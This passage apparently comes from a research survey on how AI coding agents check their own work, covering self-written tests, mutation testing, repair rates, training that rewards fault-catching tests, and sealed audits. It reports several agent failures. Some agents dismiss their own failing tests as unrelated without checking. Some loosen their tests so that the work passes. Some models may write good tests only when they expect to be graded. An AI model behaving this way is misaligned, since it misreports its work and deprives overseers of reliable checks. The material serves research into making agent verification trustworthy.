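Even that comparison is rough. The classifier matched patterns in the text of the tests and agreed with human labels on the category in 86.7% of a sample. Under the study's definitions, a test asserting that 1900 is not a leap year would probably count as weak because it checks a yes-or-no statement without comparing values, yet it would catch the leap-year fault. A test that compared the output for 1900 with the wrong expected answer would count as strong. The pull requests, which date from December 2024 to July 2025, also predate all the models in the TerminalBench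 study. They show what agents left in the codebase but omit any checks the agents ran and then discarded.

Mutation testing judges tests more directly, by putting deliberate faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. The SWE-Mutation benchmark (Sun et al., Findings of ACL 2026) applies this method to model-written tests on 800 tasks in ten programming languages. Agents create the faulty versions, so the faults can be more realistic than a plus sign swapped for a minus sign. Luo and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that current models can struggle to write tests that distinguish correct programs from realistically faulty ones.

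A good test suite must accept correct solutions as well as reject incorrect ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, point out that SWE-Mutation has 2,636 incorrect versions but no pool of alternative correct ones. A test suite could therefore do well on it by accepting the reference solution and rejecting everything else. Their own benchmark has 619 tasks, with an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect solutions per task, collected from earlier agent runs.

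GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Its tests reproduced the original fault and classified every solution correctly on just 9.21% of tasks, the best result of any configuration. That standard is very demanding because it requires more than a hundred correct classifications on one task, and the researchers had removed the easier tasks. The average rejection and acceptance rates better indicate how the tests would perform on a single solution.

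These tests mostly erred by rejecting good work, whereas agents on TerminalBench mostly erred by accepting bad work. One possible reason is that when an agent misreads a task, its own tests tend to repeat the mistake. When the same kind of test is run on another agent's code, it may reject a good solution that differs in some detail.

Lu and colleagues give an example from Caddy, a web server that failed to start if its default setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test detected the original fault and accepted the reference solution. But the test also required an error message when the setting was empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a correct solution. It also didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a solution that the official tests rejected for getting the order wrong. The task description didn't mention order either, so it is hard to call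 this the agent's error. Some of the disagreement in the benchmark arises because the agent's tests and the official tests differ on behavior that the task description doesn't specify.

A test can also preserve a fault instead of exposing it. Suppose an agent runs its leap-year function on 1900, which was not a leap year, gets "yes" and writes a test that expects "yes". The test passes, but it would fail if the function were corrected. Banik and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models often wrote tests this way, basing the expected result on what the program did instead of what it should do.

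Mutation testing is a weaker measure of self-verification when the code being tested may already contain bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), which covers 11 models, found that mutation scores can be informative when it is reasonable to assume the original code has no bugs and the aim is to catch faults introduced later. An agent checking its own code cannot make that assumption, and its tests could catch every planted fault while missing the agent's own mistakes.

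### Acting on a failed check

A good check doesn't help if the agent ignores the result. For the TerminalBench figures, judges counted an error as exposed whenever the output clearly revealed it, even if the agent didn't notice at first. The 49.36% repair rate therefore doesn't distinguish between agents that overlooked the evidence, agents that explained it away and agents that tried to repair the fault but couldn't.

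In *FeatureArc*, Wang and colleagues found that agents very often explained failures away. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with the agent's own test failing, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It checked this in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage.

Some of these dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages ending on a failed test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. A test may fail because of an old fault elsewhere or a mistake in the test itself, but the agents seldom found out why a test had failed. A quick comparison with the starting code would have settled many of these cases, and without it an agent had little basis for calling the failure unrelated.

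*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that in at least 43 of 300 "silent misses" by coding agents, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. The agent already had the evidence it needed in these cases, so better test design would not have helped.

Agents also rarely went back to earlier work. After failing one stage of a *FeatureArc* task, they did not notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. This suggests that finding the error was the bigger obstacle, although the errors they noticed may have been easier to fix. Earlier failures also hurt later work. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 22.6% of stages that followed a failed stage, compared with 70.2% of those that followed a passed one.

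This is harder than checking a single candidate because the agent has to look for old errors. The instructions for each stage asked for something new, and nobody told the agent that the previous stage had failed. Most people would expect an agent that read its instructions narrowly to test only the new request, but a feature built on faulty code is of little use to the person who asked for it.

### Repair, and why the correlation proves little

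The repair rate on TerminalBench ranged from 23.65% for Qwen3.5-9B to 75.68% for GLM-5.2. Across the ten models, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of how important recovery is.

The correlation doesn't show that better repair causes better results. Every successful repair is by definition a correct final answer, so the two measures partly count the same runs. More capable models are also likely to do better at both. In the study's per-model figures, the accuracy of the first candidate also has a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. The detection rate has a correlation of about −0.92 with final accuracy, but this doesn't mean that agents would do better if they found fewer of their errors.

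Following individual runs gives better evidence that repair matters. In the illustration with 100 candidates, agents expose errors in 42 and repair about 21 of those, in addition to the 31 that were correct from the start. Repairing every exposed error would make about 21 more succeed, while exposing every error and repairing them at the present rate would add only about 13. By this rough count, better repair would help more than better detection. Errors that now escape detection may also be harder to fix once found.

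Repairs can also break work that was correct. The published figures on how often this happens cover only three Qwen models and the versions trained from them. In the versions trained to check and repair their own candidates, fewer than 2% of runs went from a correct candidate to a wrong final answer. That is far below the rate in the earlier hypothetical example, where breaking one in five correct candidates would have cancelled the benefit of checking.

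After a repair, the agent has to check its work again, as it did in the Coq example, because its earlier evidence applies only to the old version. Luo and colleagues do not report how often agents rechecked their repairs. Hamdi and colleagues found that agents changed their code after testing and submitted it without another test often enough to make this a separate category. SimpleAgent's submission rule does not prevent this. It requires the latest run to finish without an error but, as the researchers describe it, does not require the agent to submit the code from that run.

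## Whether prompting or training improves self-checking

The easiest way to improve an agent's checks is to prompt the agent for better ones. On TerminalBench, agents checked nearly every candidate without being told to, but their first checks missed about four in ten of the wrong ones. Telling such an agent to check its work adds little unless the instruction also changes what it checks.

### Asking a model to look again

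In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang and colleagues asked language models to review and revise their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves, and revising sometimes made their results worse. Those models are now several generations old, and they could consult only their own earlier text. An agent that can run its code gets new evidence from each check, so it should have a better chance of correcting its mistakes.

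In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with no extra training, to write a program, write tests for it, read the results from a Python interpreter and revise. The model solved 26.3% of LiveCodeBench problems on the first turn, 27.5% by the third and 27.4% by the sixth. DAPO-Qwen-32B, a related model with more training in reasoning, rose from 28.4% to 32.8% over five turns, then fell to 31.8% by the eighth. Running the code helped the second model, but only for a few turns.

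### Asking for more tests or harsher reviews

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed how often agents wrote tests and counted how many tasks the agents solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had screened for quality. They instructed two models that often wrote no tests to write at least one new test file, and two that nearly always wrote tests not to write any.

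| Model | Instruction | Tasks where the agent changed its habit as instructed | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 322 | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 185 | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 342 | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 376 | 300 | 291 |

None of the four changes in success rate is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 went from failure to success on 27 tasks and from success to failure on 27 others, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. Its outcomes changed on 11% of the tasks where it started writing tests and on 10% of those where it wrote none in either run. Token use changed much more. Kimi K2 Thinking processed 49% fewer input tokens when it stopped writing tests, and GPT-5.2 produced 20% more output when it started.

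The study could still have missed a small effect. Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks, and by a rough calculation, Kimi's result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 1. The study also counted only new files with test-like names, so it did not count agents' other ways of verifying their work, such as running the project's existing tests or typing a quick check at the command line.

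The tests were often weak. Every model that regularly wrote tests used far more print statements than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 25 print statements per task and only 5 assertions. A printed value can help an agent find a fault only if the agent notices that the value is wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether good tests help, but it does show that asking agents for more of the tests they already write is a poor way to improve their work.

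A harsher instruction did no better. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B submit a repair for each of the same 500 issues and then audit it up to three times. The prompt told the agent to assume its repair was wrong until it had proved otherwise, to work out the right result from the issue before looking at the code's output, and to try edge cases such as empty inputs and boundary values. These instructions were sensible and covered most of the testing faults described so far.

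Even so, between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. An audit should leave a correct repair alone, but the agent finished with only 184 of the 500 issues solved. Even if every change had been to a wrong repair, a typical audit would have left roughly two thirds of the wrong repairs unchanged. A separate run with one attempt per issue and no audits solved 189, using less than a quarter as many steps.

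Mohsin and colleagues had more success when the scaffold enforced a specific check. The agent wrote a script to reproduce the reported fault, and the scaffold ran it with and without the repair. If the script passed both times, it had not tested the fault, so the repair got no credit. For example, a test that 2024 is a leap year passes whether or not the function handles century years correctly.

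The agent solved 264 issues when this check guided a search over where and how to make the repair. Without the second run of the script, the same search solved 237, close to the 234 solved by making eight attempts. The gain came from better evidence, since the model was the same throughout. However, the scaffold specified the check, so this method improves the agent's work without giving it more responsibility for quality.

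Prompts may be better at discouraging agents from pursuing the wrong goal than at getting them to write good tests. In the Angular experiment, the warning against treating the grader as the goal may have helped Claude keep its library sound, but it did little for GPT. Neither agent wrote its own test files.

### Practising on the student's own mistakes

Training can give a model practice that an instruction cannot. Luo and colleagues used a stronger teacher model, GLM-5.2, to train three Qwen3.5 student models. They call the method student-conditioned verification distillation.

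The teacher takes over a student's complete candidate, under a temporary instruction to check it, repair any fault and check again. If the session passes the task's evaluator, the student trains on the teacher's part, with its own part serving only as context. The researchers delete the temporary instruction before training. Correct candidates can stay in the training set, so the student also learns how to finish when there is nothing to repair.

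For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on sessions in which the teacher did the whole task. Both training sets covered the same tasks, with about 7,500 sessions for each student. The table gives the share of TerminalBench 2.1 tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Student | Before training | Trained on whole teacher sessions | Trained on the teacher's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
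| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Students trained with the new method scored 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points higher than the untrained students. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses a different kind of task and a different scaffold, training on whole teacher sessions lowered scores by 6 to 26 points, while the new method changed them by −2.2 to +4.3 points.

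Luo and colleagues argue that a student needs to practise on its own kinds of mistakes, which differ from a stronger model's. In a further test with the 9-billion-parameter student, they varied only which model wrote the candidates. The student scored 33.3% after training on its own candidates and 29.2% after training on the teacher's. This supports the argument, although scores varied by a couple of points between runs.

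Better checking and repair explain only part of the improvement. On average, the students' first candidates became 5.5 points more accurate, and the net gain after the first candidate grew by 7.2 points. The students outperformed those trained on whole teacher sessions by about 7 points, of which about 4 came from better first candidates. The improvement in first candidates is surprising because the students had trained only on what happened after a candidate existed. They may have picked up general programming skill from the teacher's repairs, or learned to test pieces of a solution earlier.

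The measure of improvement after the candidate answer counts how many wrong candidates became correct, so it combines finding faults with repairing them. It doesn't show whether the students learned to choose more revealing checks or mainly got better at fixing the faults they found.

### Rewarding tests that catch faults

Mohsin and colleagues rewarded the tests directly. They took 230 of the 500 issues for training and kept the other 270 for evaluation.

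In the first stage, the agent learned to imitate 5,061 recorded sessions. Sessions were given more weight if the repair had passed the benchmark's tests, if the agent had tried a new approach after a check ruled out the old one, and if it had used few steps. In some sessions, only the agent's own check had confirmed the repair, so the training set could include wrong repairs. This stage raised the share of the 270 issues solved on the first attempt from 31.9% to 35.2%.

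The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The agent makes six attempts at each issue, and each attempt produces a repair and a test. The training program then creates altered versions of the repair, some by fixed rules, such as shifting a boundary, and some with a separate language model. The benchmark's tests determine which versions are wrong. The program also adds wrong repairs from the agent's other attempts to this set. This is mutation testing with an added check that each planted fault is a fault by the benchmark's standard.

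An attempt earns 3 points for a correct repair. It earns up to 1 more point for the share of wrong versions its test catches, plus half a point if the test catches them all. A version counts as caught only if an assertion fails, so a test that crashes earns nothing. The attempt loses half a point if its test accepts a wrong repair, and a quarter of a point if its test rejects a correct one. The invented example below has eight wrong versions. The scores leave out two small bonuses, for where the agent makes its edit and for reproducing the fault first.

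| Attempt | Repair | What its test does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Accepts the repair and catches all 8 | 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
| 2 | Correct | Accepts the repair and catches 2 | 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 |
| 3 | Wrong | Rejects the repair and catches 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Wrong | Accepts the repair and catches 2 | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 |

A grader that scored only the repair would not distinguish attempt 1 from attempt 2, or attempt 3 from attempt 4. This training gives an agent a higher score for a test that exposes its own failure than for one that hides it. A correct repair always scores higher than a wrong one, so good tests cannot make up for a wrong repair. The training also gives extra credit for individual assertions, especially those that catch faults the others miss.

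After this stage, the agent solved 43.0% of the 270 issues on the first attempt. In controls starting from the same first-stage model, training that rewarded only correct repairs reached 39.6%, and adding the score for tests raised this to 40.7%. Credit for individual assertions added the remaining 2.3 points. An ordinary outcome reward alone would therefore have produced more than half of the second stage's gain.

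The rewards for tests had a larger effect on the tests themselves. Mohsin and colleagues had each version of the agent write tests for the same repairs. The first-stage model's tests rejected 73% of the wrong repairs. This rose to 78% with the outcome reward alone and to 87% with the full reward. Acceptance of correct repairs also rose, from 72% to 80%. The small improvement from the outcome reward fits the earlier argument that such rewards can teach checking when a check helps the agent pass.

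Some of this skill was specific to the faults used in training. The final tests caught 91% of faults generated by familiar rules but only 74% of the mistakes in repairs written by other systems. When a test accepted a repair, the repair was correct only 41.7% of the time, up from 26.8% after the first stage. The last two figures are low partly because the collection contained far more wrong repairs than correct ones.

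The trained model's better tests also raised the share of issues solved from 31.9% to 36.5% when paired with the original model's repairs. The share rose because the tests changed which repair the system returned.

The 270 issues were not entirely new, because they had appeared in the earlier diagnostic that shaped the method, though not in the training. Results on the harder SWE-bench Pro are somewhat reassuring, since the share of tasks solved there rose from 2.3% to 15.7% after the first stage and to 20.2% after the second. Part of the first increase may reflect learning to work with the scaffold, as the share of runs with a formatting or context-length problem fell from 39% to 26%.

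### Rewarding each turn

In *ReVeal*, the model alternates between writing a program and writing tests for it, with up to three turns in training. Jin and colleagues trained DAPO-Qwen-32B on 11,151 competition problems, each with a reference solution and hidden tests. The reward for the first program is its pass rate, and each later program is rewarded for improving on the previous program's pass rate. The reward for a set of tests is the share that the reference solution passes, plus any improvement in the next program.

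Suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests. The model then writes five tests, the reference solution passes four of them, and the next program passes 70% of the hidden tests. The rewards are 0.4 for the first program, 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 for the tests, and 0.3 for the second program. Every turn also gets a larger reward for the final result, here 1 for correct formatting plus 5 × 0.7, for a total of 4.5.

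The reward for the tests is never applied to the program that precedes them. Reinforcement learning often applies a later reward to every earlier step, which here would reward a bad program for the good tests written after it. Jin and colleagues also consider a reward for correctly judging whether a program works. If that reward also applied to the program, the model could earn it by writing an obviously wrong program and then judging it wrong. Keeping the two rewards separate removes this incentive.

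The trained model solved 34.8% of LiveCodeBench problems on its first turn and 38.7% by the twenty-fifth, although it had practised with only three turns. A model trained with ordinary single-attempt reinforcement learning solved 32.8%. On CodeContests, another set of competition problems, the trained model solved 33.6% after 25 turns, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. Over the same turns, the trained model broke none of its correct programs.

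More of the improvement comes from the loop than from the special rewards. With a reward only for the final result, the same loop reached 36.1% on LiveCodeBench after eight turns, compared with 37.7% for the full method. Removing only the points for valid tests raised the LiveCodeBench score slightly, to 38.0%, but lowered the CodeContests score from 30.4% to 28.2%, so the separate value of those points is uncertain.

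One reason may be that they reward tests for being valid, whether or not the tests can expose faults. The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 88% during training. But a test that 2024 is a leap year is valid and would earn full marks, even though it cannot reveal that a program lacks the century rule. The model is rewarded for finding faults only indirectly, when a test leads to a better program on the next turn. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* rewards this more directly, by counting the faults a test catches.

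### Learning to judge an answer

Two other methods train models to judge answers without running code. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model answered each problem eight times, and a program labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known one. The researchers discarded malformed answers and problems that the model never got right. They then showed the model a problem with one of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label.

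Half of the answers in each batch are correct and half are wrong. Without this balance, a model that got 90% of its answers wrong could score 90% by marking them all as wrong.

Models trained only to judge answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the models trained to judge averaged 21.7% accuracy compared with 20.2% at the smallest size, 29.5% compared with 28.5% at the middle size, and 38.4% compared with 38.9% at the largest. The largest model trained to judge also needed about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart.

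Chen and colleagues then alternated the two kinds of training. After several rounds of solving, the model practised judging the answers it had just produced. This raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training on solving alone. Mixing both tasks into every training step worked less well, and for the largest model it was worse than training on solving alone.

The paper argues that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to verify answers, but its results for the largest model support this less clearly. Training that model to solve problems raised its accuracy at judging another system's solutions from 64.5% to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% it reached when trained to judge. Only the smallest model showed a large difference between the two kinds of training (46.0% after training on solving and 62.3% after training on judging). Much larger models may not have the same weakness.

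A verdict on a solution can be correct without identifying the mistake. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier to write useful criticism as well. Their method relies on mistakes being easier to find with a correct solution for comparison. They used two copies of the same model and showed only one of them the reference solution. The other copy wrote a verdict and criticism of an attempted solution, and training shifted its word choices towards what the informed copy would have written at each point. It was also rewarded for a correct verdict. After training, the verifier is used without a reference solution.

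The researchers tested this on problems that the model Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved. One copy of the model attempted a problem, then revised its answer for up to 20 rounds in response to criticism from the trained verifier. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% with no verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. On the easier of two sets of hard mathematics problems, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4%. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped only slightly, and training it on finished critiques from the informed copy did not help.

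Better criticism and better verdicts both helped. To isolate the effect of criticism, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true one. On the less extreme mathematics set, the untrained verifier's criticism added 5.2 points compared with a bare message that the answer seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's criticism added a further 3.2.

They also trained the problem-solving model while the verifier criticised its attempts. The model's first attempts improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on the same set, even with no verifier present. Longer ordinary training had brought no further gain.

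### The grader moves to the check

In all five methods, the model works without outside verdicts after training, but the training itself depends on information that the model could not have produced reliably by itself.

| Method | What the model learns from | Outside information in training |
|---|---|---|
| Student-conditioned distillation (Luo and colleagues) | A teacher's checks and repairs | A stronger model and the task's evaluator |
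| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | Imitation, then rewards for correct repairs and for tests that catch wrong ones | The benchmark's tests |
| *ReVeal* | Rewards for better programs and valid tests | Hidden tests and reference solutions |
| *Learning to Self-Verify* | Rewards for correct verdicts | Known answers |
| *Self-Trained Verification* | Criticism from a copy that has seen the solution | Reference solutions and known answers |

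Unlike training with an ordinary outcome reward, these methods use a grader to score the model's checks or to select which ones it should copy. The closest factory parallel is Company B, where inspectors audited the operators' own inspections. The methods still use an outside grader, in the hope that the agent will need it less later.

Some of the results suggest that rewarding tests doesn't help when the outside information is missing. Mohsin and colleagues trained one model with a reward for tests that were self-consistent, without any faulty versions for the tests to catch. It solved 38.1% of the issues, compared with 39.6% when only correct repairs were rewarded. Agreement between a test and a repair is a poor basis for reward because the test can share the repair's mistakes.

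A full reference solution may not be necessary, though. Wu and Raghunathan also trained a model on its own criticism, without first training it to criticize. Its first attempts then solved 29.8% of the hard mathematics problems, up from 23.7% before training. When the trained verifier supplied the criticism instead, the figure was 31.2%. The model that used its own criticism never saw a reference solution, but its reward still depended on known answers.

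Most of this research is on mathematics and programming, where known answers and good test suites are easiest to find. For a research brief or a change to a shared file store, a developer would first have to establish which checks were good. Training against a flawed grader of checks could produce bad checking, just as training against a flawed grader of output produces bad work.

### Better skill, or a habit that lasts

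Most of this evidence concerns how well models check, because the experiments usually require them to check. In *ReVeal*, the prompt requires the model to alternate between writing programs and writing tests. In *Self-Trained Verification*, an outer program calls the verifier after each attempt, and in *Learning to Self-Verify*, the model's task is to judge an answer.

Student-conditioned distillation comes closer to training a habit. Before training, Luo and colleagues removed the instruction to verify, so the students learned to check and repair without being asked. But the untrained students already checked at least 98% of their candidates, so training could hardly make checking more frequent. The improvement must come from better work, including better checks or repairs.

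*Learning to Self-Verify* includes one experiment on whether models correct mistakes without being asked. The researchers took reasoning from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, planted mistakes in it and had models continue from there. The model that had practised judging answers reached the right result more often than one that had practised only solving, so it seems to have applied its checking skill on its own. The task was limited to mathematics with a single right answer, and the model had no tools to choose from.

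An agent that almost always tests its work on one benchmark may rarely do so on another. Mohsin and colleagues recorded how often an agent tested a repair after making it. After the first stage of training, it did so in 93% of runs on SWE-bench Verified but in only 18.5% on SWE-bench Pro. The figures before training were 92% and 11%, so training helped a little on the harder benchmark but left a large gap. Some SWE-bench Pro projects may be harder to run, and a long task may use up the agent's budget before it can test.

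These experiments also do not vary whether the model expects someone else to check its work later. A model rewarded for good tests may write them only because it believes the grader rewards them. The o3 experiments suggest this is a real possibility. Such a model could stop writing good tests when it expects nobody to score them.

### Requirements that no grader scores

None of the five methods directly rewards an agent for checking something that the outside labels leave out, and one of them can penalise it. In the earlier example of the beginner-friendly error message, the tests check only the type of error. Suppose an agent trained as in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* writes a repair with a confusing message and a test that catches the problem. The benchmark accepts the repair, so the training program treats the agent's test as having rejected correct work and deducts a quarter of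 a point. If the agent rewrites the message, it avoids the penalty but earns nothing for the improvement.

The collection of faulty versions has the same gap. Mohsin and colleagues leave out any version that passes the benchmark's tests, because they cannot be sure it is wrong. A version whose only difference is a worse error message would pass and be left out, so a test earns no credit for catching it.

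The penalty exists because agents' tests often reject correct work by insisting on details that nobody asked for, as GPT-5.6 Sol's test for the Caddy web server did. When Mohsin and colleagues also penalised individual assertions for rejecting correct repairs, the share of correct repairs accepted rose from 78% to 84%. But the penalty also discourages agents from testing real requirements that the benchmark omits, because training penalises these tests in the same way as tests of invented requirements.

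Jin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in *ReVeal*. A slow program that passes all the hidden tests counts as fully correct, so the model isn't rewarded for checking a program's speed beyond what those tests require. Jin and colleagues suggest adding tests with very large inputs and reporting running time to the model. This would probably help with speed, but only because the researchers had thought of speed and added it to the grader.

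Imitation gives a model somewhat more chance to learn self-checking. In student-conditioned distillation, the evaluator selects which sessions to keep, but the student learns from everything the teacher does in them. If the teacher rereads an error message or tries an input that the evaluator never tests, the student may copy that habit too. This would depend on how often the teacher makes such checks. Luo and colleagues scored their students only with the benchmarks' own evaluators, so they did not measure self-checking directly.

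## How independent a check must be from the agent

Training can improve an agent's checks, but the agent still chooses what to test and which result to count as correct. Those choices can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a shop asks an agent to write a program that accepts returns within 30 days of delivery.

The agent might make its tests easier, for example by changing a failing test of a return on day 30 to day 10 instead of fixing the program. Or it might misread the request and count the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. If its tests count from the order date too, they will pass, and a customer whose parcel took a week to arrive will lose a week of the return period. The agent might also write a correct program but test only the situations it thought of. If the goods in every test arrive on the day they were ordered, the tests will still pass when somebody later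 changes the program to count from the order date.

Sion and April (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An agent can't loosen a test that someone else controls, but an outside tester may still misread the request in the same way as the agent or overlook the same situation.

### Agents that rewrite their own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a weak program for playing an Atari game and let it rewrite both the program and its tests in each of ten rounds. The researchers scored the results on hidden games under conditions the agent could not observe, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move instead of making the one the program chose.

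On Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, GPT-5.5's final programs averaged 7.4 points but got a perfect score on its own tests. Random play scores 1.7 and a human scores 30.5. Across seven models and five games, every final self-score was at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the 35 game results were worse than random play. Six of those 15 were on Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21, so the difference is too small to mean much.

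An agent that passes all its own tests isn't claiming that its program plays like a human, and the agents could not have known about the changed conditions. It is more revealing to check whether the pass rate falls when the program gets worse. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%.

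The researchers then added a sealed audit. After each round, a fixed script runs the new program and the last accepted one on a separate set of hidden games. If the new program scores lower by more than a set margin, the script rejects it and restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the script accepted or rejected its work.

The table compares the sealed audit with other rules on Breakout. Each figure is the average hidden score of three runs, plus or minus half the gap between the best and worst run.

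| Model | No gate | Tests may only get stricter | Agent's own tests decide | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
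| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Forbidding agents from making their tests easier lowered the average for four of the six models, so easier tests can't be the whole problem. A test can also become stricter about something that hardly affects the score.

All six models did better with the sealed audit than with no gate. Five also did better with it than with the version that revealed scores, and the sixth did equally well with both. Guo and colleagues argue that a revealed score becomes a new target for the agent. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The three sealed runs with Doubao differed by as much as 52 points, and if secrecy made no difference, the five models that didn't tie would still all do better with the same version about one time in 16.

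The rules in the table also did not give agents equal numbers of attempts. In a smaller comparison of four models with equal attempts, the average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from going back to the old version whenever the new one failed the agent's own tests, which required no outside evidence. This supports keeping a fallback more strongly than it supports taking the test away from the agent.

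A sealed audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final hidden score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later programs, so the agent ended with the worse version.

### How much an agent's own evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the share of good changes that the gate rejects and β the share of bad changes that it accepts. A change is bad here if it makes the program worse. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of the evidence after a good change and P₋ the distribution after a bad one. Then

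α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if good and bad changes produce each kind of evidence equally often, and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them.

A gate accepts a change when the evidence falls in some set. This happens with probability 1 − α after a good change and β after a bad one. The difference, 1 − α − β, can't exceed the largest difference in probability for any event, which is the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence after good and bad changes.

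Suppose an agent sees only whether its tests pass, and they pass after 95% of good changes and 75% of bad ones. The distance is then 0.2. A gate that accepts exactly the changes that pass rejects 5% of good changes and accepts 75% of bad ones, so its two error rates add up to 80%. A different rule could lower one rate by raising the other, but no rule could bring the sum below 80%, so at least one rate must be 40% or more.

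The bound takes the distance as given, so it doesn't prove that an agent's own evidence is poor. On TerminalBench, agents' first checks passed about 90% of correct candidates and 39% of wrong ones, so the distance there is at least about 0.5. An agent can increase the distance by running a better test. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't show that a sealed audit is necessary or the best remedy. The same arithmetic applies to an outside gate, which helps only if its evidence separates good changes from bad ones better than the agent's does.

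### Mistakes that code and tests share

Controlling who runs an agent's tests does not correct the agent's misreading of a task. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much an agent's own code impairs the tests it writes. They collected faulty model-written programs for short Python tasks and kept the hardest fault to detect for each task. Five models then wrote tests, either in a conversation that already contained the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

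Tests written in the same conversation as the code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected 25%. Both sets ran more than 95% of the lines of code, so coverage does not explain the difference. The tests often triggered the fault but expected the wrong output. When models that could see the code were asked to reason step by step or question their own tests, their detection rate was still about 13 percentage points below that of tests written from the description alone. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one.

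Checking in a new conversation still missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had picked difficult ones, but hiding the code also can't help when the description itself makes the mistake likely.

Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a working data pipeline in which two programs produced the same wrong count. The pipeline compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted the objects that one listed as still in orbit and the other did not. One program counted from the source files, and the other queried a graph of linked records built from those files. Both got 932, but the correct number was 220.

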